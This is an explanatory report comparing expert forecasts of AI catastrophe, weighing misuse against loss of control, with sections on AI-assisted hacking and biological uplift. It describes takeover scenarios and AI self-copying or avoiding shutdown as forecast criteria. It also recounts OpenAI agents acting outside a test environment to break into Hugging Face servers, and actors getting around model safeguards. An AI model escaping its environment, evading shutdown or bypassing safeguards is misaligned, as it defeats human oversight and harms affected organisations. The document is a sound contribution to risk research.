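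For the largest disasters, the panel considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. That would be about 800 million people. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI advances by 2030:

| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
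| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, while in the slow one it is a capable assistant to human workers.

The figures combine every way in which AI could cause the catastrophe, so a fivefold increase by 2100 is not specific evidence for loss of control, even though the argument for that danger relies heavily on fast progress. Forecasters mostly said the risk rises because faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which applies to engineered pandemics as much as to loss of control. Some also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed so many people.

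The panel's forecasts on authoritarian government are relevant to misuse by powerful groups. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that by 2040 two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian. Panelists who expected more democracies to become authoritarian argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. Such a change would be well short of a permanent dictatorship, but it would be deliberate harm on a very large scale.

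### Why the two surveys disagree

The surveys differ most over how likely an AI disaster is in the next few years. In the LEAP survey, both experts and superforecasters gave the smaller event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, if it happens at all. Combining that with their other answers puts the overall chance of such an event by 2031 at roughly 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

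The Delphi experts gave weapons and cyberattacks alone a 21% probability, over a slightly shorter period and with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. The threshold for financial loss was about the same. A stricter condition should normally have a lower probability, so at least one group's estimate is probably quite inaccurate, unless the groups understood the questions very differently.

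Part of the difference arises because LEAP reports medians, which a few very high answers barely affect, while the Delphi study reports averages. In the example of seven experts at 5% and three at 60%, the median is 5%.

The Delphi experts may also have added up losses over five years, while LEAP asked about a single event. Someone who adds up losses could expect a "catastrophe" from cyberattacks without expecting any single disastrous attack. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, the median LEAP expert expects reported losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If losses rise steadily between those years, the total from 2026 onward will pass $100 billion during 2029. Much of that would be ordinary fraud, which the Delphi study rated separately, and some of it would happen without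 AI.

The participants were also different. Saeri and colleagues invited experts by email, asked them to nominate colleagues, and let others volunteer through a public form. Of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, about one in five completed the survey. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to complete a long survey about its dangers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the estimates.

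A panel that was alarmed about AI in general would rate every risk higher by a similar amount, which would not change the ranking. A bigger problem for the ranking is that experts chose their own fields and rated only those. Nearly half the panel claimed expertise in misalignment and less than a third in weapons and cyberattacks. People often study a danger because they already think it is serious, so each figure may reflect the concerns of specialists in that danger. If misalignment researchers are more alarmed about their field than security researchers are about theirs, the survey makes misalignment look relatively worse than a neutral panel would. Weapons led more clearly in the top-concerns question, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence because that question did not ask about catastrophe.

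The Delphi estimates look high overall. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the same event could belong to several categories and the risks probably rise and fall together. Even so, experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe after pragmatic mitigations, including the risk that AI works less well for some groups of people than for others. It is hard to see how that risk would have even a 5% chance of causing as much harm as a million deaths within five years.

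Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if things given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and nobody can yet check this for forecasts of AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. But they note that in earlier research, such specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

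LEAP's experts may have made a different mistake, by underestimating how quickly AI would improve. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than AI company leaders, who warn of imminent superintelligence. But the leaders may be wrong instead. The experts also disagreed with each other, which accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

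After the panel's ninth wave, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, which is some evidence for the faster forecasts. The panel's estimates of catastrophe rise steeply with the speed of progress, so its rapid-progress figures probably deserve more weight now than when it gave them.

### Changes since the surveys

Both groups answered before the Hugging Face break-in became public in July 2026, and the Delphi experts had finished eight months earlier. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) discussed the Delphi results and the break-in together later that month, so a reader could easily have mistaken the survey for a response to the break-in.

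Policy has also changed. In the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not meet the survey's condition because the models were already public, but it shows how quickly government policy can depart from "business as usual".

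Amodei became more worried about loss of control after the July incident, and some of the surveyed experts may have too. Others may have become more worried about cyberattacks, since an agent that can break into a company by itself would also be useful to a criminal. The gap in the Delphi study is small. Misalignment would have drawn level with weapons and cyberattacks if one in ten raters had since raised their estimate for misalignment by 40 points and the estimates for weapons had stayed the same.

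## How experts divide the risk of human extinction between causes

The Delphi experts thought weapons and cyberattacks slightly likelier than misalignment to cause a catastrophe, but in that study a $100 billion loss was enough to count as one. Extinction is a far higher threshold, and it changes the ranking for some people. Those who think AI might well wipe out humanity this century mostly expect loss of control to be the cause, while those who think this very unlikely rate the two causes about equally.

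Most of the evidence comes from surveys between 2020 and 2023, when AI agents could do little on their own. It shows fairly well how experts reasoned then, but their estimates have probably changed since.

### A narrower question with a higher answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey followed similar ones in 2016 and 2022. About 15% of the people who received the invitation responded.

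Some 1,345 of them rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These five drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from the most people:

- AI spreads false information, such as deepfakes (86%).
- AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale (79%).
- AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%).
- Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations (73%).
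- AI makes economic inequality worse (71%).

Several of these scenarios are misuse and none is loss of control, so experts seem much more concerned about misuse. But a scenario can be concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and Grace and colleagues say they can't separate the two in their results. Deepfakes ranked first, which suggests that many respondents were not thinking mainly about mass death.

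The survey also included three versions of a direct question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". No respondent saw more than one version.

| Cause in the question | People who answered | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

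The median answer was higher for the narrower question about control, which is logically inconsistent. If people go extinct because they can't control AI, then AI advances have caused their extinction, so the general risk must be at least as large as the risk from loss of control. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two averages less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 survey had the same two medians.

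The wording probably made the difference. Naming a cause gives people a story to imagine, which makes the outcome easier to believe than when it is stated alone. The medians also exaggerate the effect. The median doubled, perhaps because so many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, while the average rose by only about a fifth.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. Someone could reasonably answer one in six if asked how confident to be that a star will come up, and four in six if asked whether a star *could* come up. CSET argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance of this kind, so a small change in a question can produce a very different number without anyone making a mistake.

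Subtracting one median from the other is therefore the wrong way to find the share that belongs to misuse, and would give minus 5%. The survey had no extinction question about misuse alone, and the median answer to such a question might also have been 10%.

Other answers were just as sensitive to wording. The researchers collectively gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of almost a million when the question came with examples of other unlikely events.

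The researchers underestimated how fast AI would progress. They expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, and it took about three. They also doubted that AI systems would seek power, which is one of the main elements of loss of control. Of 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one the median researcher considered less likely than not.

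### Scenarios for an existential catastrophe

A survey can avoid part of this problem by having each person divide the risk among several causes. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, did this with researchers who work on AI safety and governance. They contacted 135 people in August 2020 and got 75 responses. Everyone had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and then say how likely each of these explanations was:

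- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence, and people permanently lose theirs.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans far worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.
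- Something else happens.

The scenarios about influence and easily measured goals come from a 2019 essay by Christiano. These two and the scenario of a single hostile system make up the loss-of-control side, and the median researcher gave the three a combined 50%. War and misuse averaged between 15% and 18% each, or about a third of the total together. War belongs mostly on the misuse side, because in this scenario people deliberately use the weapons that cause the catastrophe.

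So loss of control was ahead by roughly three to two. But the survey listed six options, of which three were kinds of loss of control and two were kinds of deliberate harm. A person who knew nothing and spread the probability evenly over them would also give loss of control 50% and deliberate harm 33%. The lead could therefore just reflect how many options the survey listed for each.

Individual researchers divided the risk unevenly. Nearly all of them considered at least one scenario unlikely, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher. These strong opinions mostly canceled out across the group. The researchers also had little confidence in their answers, typically rating it 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

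"Something else" had the highest median of any option, at 20%. Most of the scenarios people described under it had never been made public. If specialists in AI risk gave the highest probability to scenarios that were mostly not public, their ranking of the familiar ones deserves only modest weight.

Estimates also depend on which specialists are surveyed. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this survey with one from 2012 to 2014. In the earlier survey, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI gave about a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, while ordinary technical researchers gave about 7%.

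### Catastrophes that people could recover from

None of these surveys compares extinction with smaller catastrophes for each cause. The May 2023 essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* does, but its figures are a small team's own guesses. The team entered it in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

The estimate assumes that by 2070 someone builds AI able to do all economically valuable mental work as well as a human professional. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if this happened. Multiplying these gives about 17%. The essay divides this by 65%, its figure for the chance of getting such AI by 2070, to get 26%.

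To split the 26% by cause, the essay describes 16 possible worlds, which differ in whether competition is intense or mild, whether AI progress is fast or slow, whether there is one advanced system or several, and whether they are aligned. For each world, the team guessed how likely it was, how often a catastrophe there would come from loss of control, and how often humanity would never recover.

| Type of catastrophe | Loss of control | Other causes |
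|---|---|---|
| Humanity never recovers | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Humanity recovers | 3.3% | 10.9% |
| Both types together | 9.1% | 16.9% |

Catastrophes in general are more likely to come from other causes (16.9%) than from loss of control (9.1%), but the two are almost equally likely to cause a permanent catastrophe. This is because, in this estimate, humanity fails to recover from about 63% of loss-of-control catastrophes and only about 36% of the others. The gap between the causes therefore depends on how severe a catastrophe must be to count.

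The tie depends on those recovery rates, which are guesses. The essay assumes that at least 20% of the catastrophes from other causes are permanent, because engineered pandemics and nuclear war could be so devastating. If the share were 20% overall, the 6.0% would fall to 3.4% and loss of control would clearly rank higher.

"Other causes" is also broader than misuse. It includes pandemics and wars that people start with AI's help and dictatorships that AI makes permanent, but also competition that gradually erodes human values without anybody intending it. Misuse alone must therefore account for less than 6.0%. On the other hand, a reader pointed out that the essay had left out cyberattacks, and a member of the team agreed that they hadn't really thought about them.

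The starting figure of 26% is also unreliable, because Metaculus might count a plague that terrorists made with AI as a biological catastrophe rather than an AI one. In that case, the 26% leaves out some of the misuse that the essay then tries to measure. The essay recommends independent testing of its claims. The difference between 5.7% and 6.0% is meaningless, and the essay is more useful for showing how the ranking depends on recovery.

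### Two groups with different rankings

The clearest answer to whether extinction changes the ranking comes from a debate among just 22 people. The debate grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the tournament from June to October 2022, forecasting catastrophic risks. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about extinction from nuclear and biological causes, but the gap was much wider for AI.

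To find out why, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, set up what they call an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. They recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two groups worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and each person estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 from several causes.

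| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median of the worried group | Median of the skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems cause it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI systems cause it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The worried group considered a deliberate act by AI 24 times as likely as misuse to cause extinction. The skeptics considered misuse as likely as the other two causes combined, or slightly more likely than either one. But differences of a hundredth of a percentage point are too small for anyone to judge reliably.

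The groups' estimates differed by a factor of 600 for the risk that AI systems kill everyone on purpose, but by a factor of only about 17 for the risk that people use AI to do it. Most of the disagreement over whether AI will cause extinction is about loss of control.

Although the skeptics thought AI was less likely to cause extinction, they gave a higher chance than the worried group to a less extreme outcome, in which misuse of AI makes human life much worse by 2100, with average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The skeptics put the chance at 4%, and the worried group put it at 2%.

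Rosenberg and colleagues chose these people because they disagreed, so the results can't show how many experts hold each view. They also defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years, which excludes an AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive but powerless. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Including permanent disempowerment in the definition would probably raise the figures for loss of control most, although the possibility of a permanent human dictatorship would also raise those for misuse somewhat.

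The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The worried group gave a 40% chance of at least one of them, and the skeptics gave 30%. But the worried group placed nearly all of that risk before 2100, while the skeptics placed most of it after 2200. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

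### Whether knowledge explains the difference

One possible explanation is that skeptics don't know the arguments. Severin Field looked for evidence of this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI professionals and graduate students, about 10% of the 1,090 people he contacted. Two-thirds of those who described their work were academics.

Their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The survey did not ask anyone to rank misuse against loss of control, but both views bear on the ranking. If AI is a tool with no goals, for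 example, it can wipe out humanity only by accident or because a person uses it that way.

People who saw AI as a tool generally knew less about AI safety research, and the least worried people were the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence, which Thorstad criticizes. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (According to the paper's summary, only 21% had heard of it at all, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.)

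That doesn't show that learning the ideas makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and those who find the concerns convincing may take jobs in the field. The survey's safety researchers were also a tiny group, mostly from a single fellowship program in Cambridge, and their average scores are all consistent with a group of exactly seven people. They strongly disagreed that an AI can always be switched off, averaging 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 for academics.

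The two clusters also overlap more than their names suggest. More than three-quarters of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

The adversarial collaboration was a better test of whether knowledge changes minds, and participants mostly kept their views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, which included reading the case for worrying about AI and questioning specialists who believed it. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well. But the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

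Even that small change had little to do with persuasion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to different starting points. Skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human being is very hard, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The difficulty of killing everyone applies to a terrorist as much as to an AI system, which helps explain why the skeptics' figures were low for every cause. It doesn't explain why the worried group thought AI systems so much more dangerous than the people who might misuse them,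 a view that depends on believing AI systems will have goals of their own.

Neither side has a record of predicting AI progress that gives strong reason to trust it. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that both experts and superforecasters in the original tournament had badly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI test results that have since occurred. This counts against the skeptics' expectation of a very slow transition.

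### A question that could narrow the gap

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that ought to change people's minds. The best one they found was whether METR, or a similar organization, would conclude by December 31, 2030 that leading AI models can do all of the following outside a test environment:

- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help
- acquire resources effectively
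- avoid being shut down

The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic gave it 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Most of that would come from a "no", which would make the worried group slightly less worried. A "yes" would raise the median skeptic's risk estimate tenfold, to 1%, but leave the median worried participant's at 25%. Some of the worried group would find a "yes" reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

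The question stays open for four more years. The answer was probably still no in late 2025, when AI systems could not yet evade oversight reliably, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In 2026, OpenAI agents acted outside their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, but that does not show they could survive there. A yes also requires an evaluator to find all three abilities in the same generation of models.

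People's own colleagues might influence them more than any test result. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether the typical superforecaster would come to see at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI. For the worried group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If three did, the median worried participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic would not change theirs. Christiano is one of the five, and his 2026 forecasts give little indication that he is about to halve his estimate.

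## Whether AI-assisted attacks are approaching mass harm

People who think misuse is near can point to real AI-assisted attacks, while forecasts of an AI takeover rest mostly on argument because nobody has seen one. By December 2026 there had been many AI-assisted attacks, some of them serious, but no publicly known attack had come close to a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe. The obstacles that keep attackers below that threshold are very different in computer networks and in biology.

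### Hacking with AI

Much of the public evidence comes from AI companies, which can see how people use their models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation from September 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group left most of the work to AI. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published a year after that operation, the company describes how the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Its cases run from December 2025 to August 2026:

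- A group that Anthropic connects with Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security software recognized its malware, and rewrite the malware until nothing did. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.
- A Chinese-speaking group, at least two of whose members were undergraduates, kept AI searching around the clock for flaws that manufacturers did not know about. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible ones in a month.
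- Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.
- One French-speaking activist, running AI on stolen accounts, took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

Anthropic estimates that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is good evidence that AI gives people abilities they lacked. The attackers used Anthropic's weaker models, not its most capable ones, Fable and Mythos, so someone with unrestricted access to the best AI could probably do more than these cases show.

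The cases are poor evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, and it can see only what people do with its own models. It also has an interest in showing that it catches attackers.

The attackers mostly used their access to steal data, spy or demand money. Extortionists need victims who can still pay, and spies want the victim's network to keep running, so the people who break into the most computers usually have a reason not to destroy them.

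### More flaws than people can fix

Attackers often get in through flaws in their victims' software, and AI has made those flaws much easier to find. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

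The steady share is only partly reassuring, because the number of exploited flaws still rises with the total. If attackers exploit 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, that is about 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. The share may still rise, since attackers have had little time to use the most recently recorded flaws. The count also leaves out flaws that attackers find and keep secret, as the Chinese-speaking group did. Still, exploitation seems to have grown only about as fast as discovery, and defenders make many of the discoveries.

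Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. Smaller projects cannot work at that speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers VulnCheck's review of a public ledger of flaws that Anthropic had found with AI. The ledger marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. About 4% had a recorded fix, although maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger.

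The most dramatic case so far involved PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models to check its code found two critical flaws, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026 (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to strike before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

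Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Criminals seldom get a better opportunity than a leaked flaw in most of the world's websites, so the lack of reported mass attacks is evidence that defenders can cope in an emergency. But defenders had a fix to install because researchers had found the flaws first. If the Chinese-speaking group's AI had found them instead, website owners might not have known about them until their sites were attacked.

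### What a cyber catastrophe would take

In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. A catastrophe on the Delphi scale would have to cost ten times as much, or $100 billion. The American economy produces roughly $85 billion of goods and services a day, so an attack that halted a tenth of it would cost that much after about 12 days, if businesses never made up the lost output.

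Such an attack would have to reach a huge number of organizations through software they share, destroy data instead of copying it, and prevent a quick recovery. AI clearly helps with reach. The Russian group's self-repairing malware suggests that AI could also make a destructive attack harder to stop, since defenders usually contain malware by updating security software to recognize it. There is also some sign of attackers interfering with recovery, since the French-speaking activist tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the intrusion back.

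Attackers have therefore shown most of the necessary abilities separately, on a small scale. No one has yet had both the ability and the desire to combine them. A government at war might have both, and would be more likely to than a criminal gang.

A million deaths would be much harder to cause. Stolen data doesn't kill people directly, so an attack would have to cut off electricity, water or medical care across a large region for so long that people could not improvise. In the closest of Anthropic's cases, some of the ShinyHunters criminals claimed that, after breaking into an energy company, they could control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. Such access is worrying, but very far from enough to kill a million people. On present evidence, a cyberattack could reach the catastrophe threshold for financial losses long before the one for deaths.

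### Biological knowledge and laboratory skill

A biological attack could cause mass deaths, but an attacker needs knowledge, laboratory skill, materials and the intent to use them. AI has made the knowledge easier to get. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and how to fix failed experiments.

Knowing how to do something in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps with the practical part. They recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. (The virus in the experiment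 was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.)

Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous biological requests, were turned off. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

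| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| What experts and superforecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The two groups had almost the same number of successes, four and five, but the trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

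Other results suggest AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after the trial, so it deserves less trust than the main result. The estimate is lower than the doubling or tripling that Amodei described for models of about the same age, though the range includes a doubling.

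The effect may have been small partly because beginners could not tell when a model was wrong, and models were often wrong on one of the harder tasks. Over the weeks, participants who used AI came to think less of it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, probably because a video can show beginners what to do with their hands.

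By December 2026 most of these models were about a year and a half old. Anthropic likewise found in tests that its 2025 models fell well short of being able to help a skilled person do dangerous research, but it does not say the same of its current models. People are also getting better at using AI. The trial is therefore good evidence that 2025 models with high test scores did not enable beginners to do a virologist's work, but weaker evidence about what beginners could do now.

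It also doesn't cover people who already have some training. AI might help them more, because they can spot a bad answer and ask a better question. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a Stanford team that reported in August 2026 that it had designed a synthetic virus with a different kind of AI. The team had skills that the people in Boston lacked. If AI mainly strengthens experts, the number of dangerous people may grow slowly while the amount of harm each could do increases.

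### Materials and intent

Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and supplies. A real attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention and combine the separate tasks into a single project. Even the 5% or 6% who succeeded therefore still lacked some of what they would need to make a virus on their own. Screening DNA orders would make the materials harder to get, however good models' advice becomes.

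There is now plenty of evidence that violent people use AI. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years ago. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the group has used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of ISIS have asked it for help with homemade bombs. Police described the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

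Chatbots can still help people plan attacks. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The plans included bombings meant to kill large numbers of people and attacks on the electrical grid.

These cases weaken the argument that terrorists will not bother with new technology. But the terrorists mostly wanted help with bombs, guns and propaganda, which they used before AI. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. A pathogen is none of these. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI to change terrorism cumulatively rather than in one leap. So AI could make ordinary terrorism deadlier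 for years without anyone trying to cause a pandemic.

Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous, which scientists sometimes do to study how a pandemic might start. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that states of concern are linked to significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses and routinely get around its access controls, but not as evidence that a biological attack with Claude's help was imminent.

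A state laboratory already has skilled staff and materials, so AI may save it time without removing its main obstacle. It also has more reason than a lone killer to avoid releasing something contagious, because it would spread to the state's own population. An accident or a secret weapons program is the more natural worry. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), David Stiefel, who directs the group's biological policy work, argues that people should neither dismiss such cases nor overreact to them. He is encouraged that Anthropic caught them, though nobody knows how many it missed.

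### How much AI might raise the risk of an epidemic

No AI-assisted epidemic has happened, so estimates of the risk have to rely on judgment. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

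The median expert put it at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, presents a separate model that covers only epidemics caused by a lone attacker. The model assumes that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack.

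| Estimate | Chance per year | Over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, before the AI abilities | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Median expert, with the AI abilities | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| Lone attacker, before the AI abilities | 0.15% | 0.7% |
| Lone attacker, with the AI abilities | 1.0% | 4.9% |

In the lone-attacker model, the increase amounts to 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Dividing that by the extra 0.85% yearly chance of an epidemic gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which is above the Delphi threshold.

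Most of the forecasters expected AI to need until after 2030 to match the virologists, but tests showed that it had already done so. By their own estimates, the risk may therefore have been closer to 1.5% than to 0.3% when they answered. But in Hong and colleagues' trial, models that did very well on such tests gave beginners little practical help, and far fewer people succeeded than the experts and superforecasters who predicted the results had expected, so the forecasters' fivefold increase in risk may rely too heavily on test scores.

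In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the same experts estimated that two measures together would bring the risk back close to its starting level. Developers would keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and major economies would require DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The reduction depends on both measures, but open-weight models are already in circulation, and a determined buyer could still order from any supplier that doesn't screen.

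### Why developers restrict some abilities

Developers limit what their models will do in biology and cybersecurity because they usually can't tell why someone is asking. The researchers who found the PHP flaws needed the same abilities a criminal would, and a vaccine laboratory may ask the same questions as a weapons program. Refusing legitimate scientists does a little harm many times over, but helping the wrong person even once could do an enormous amount.

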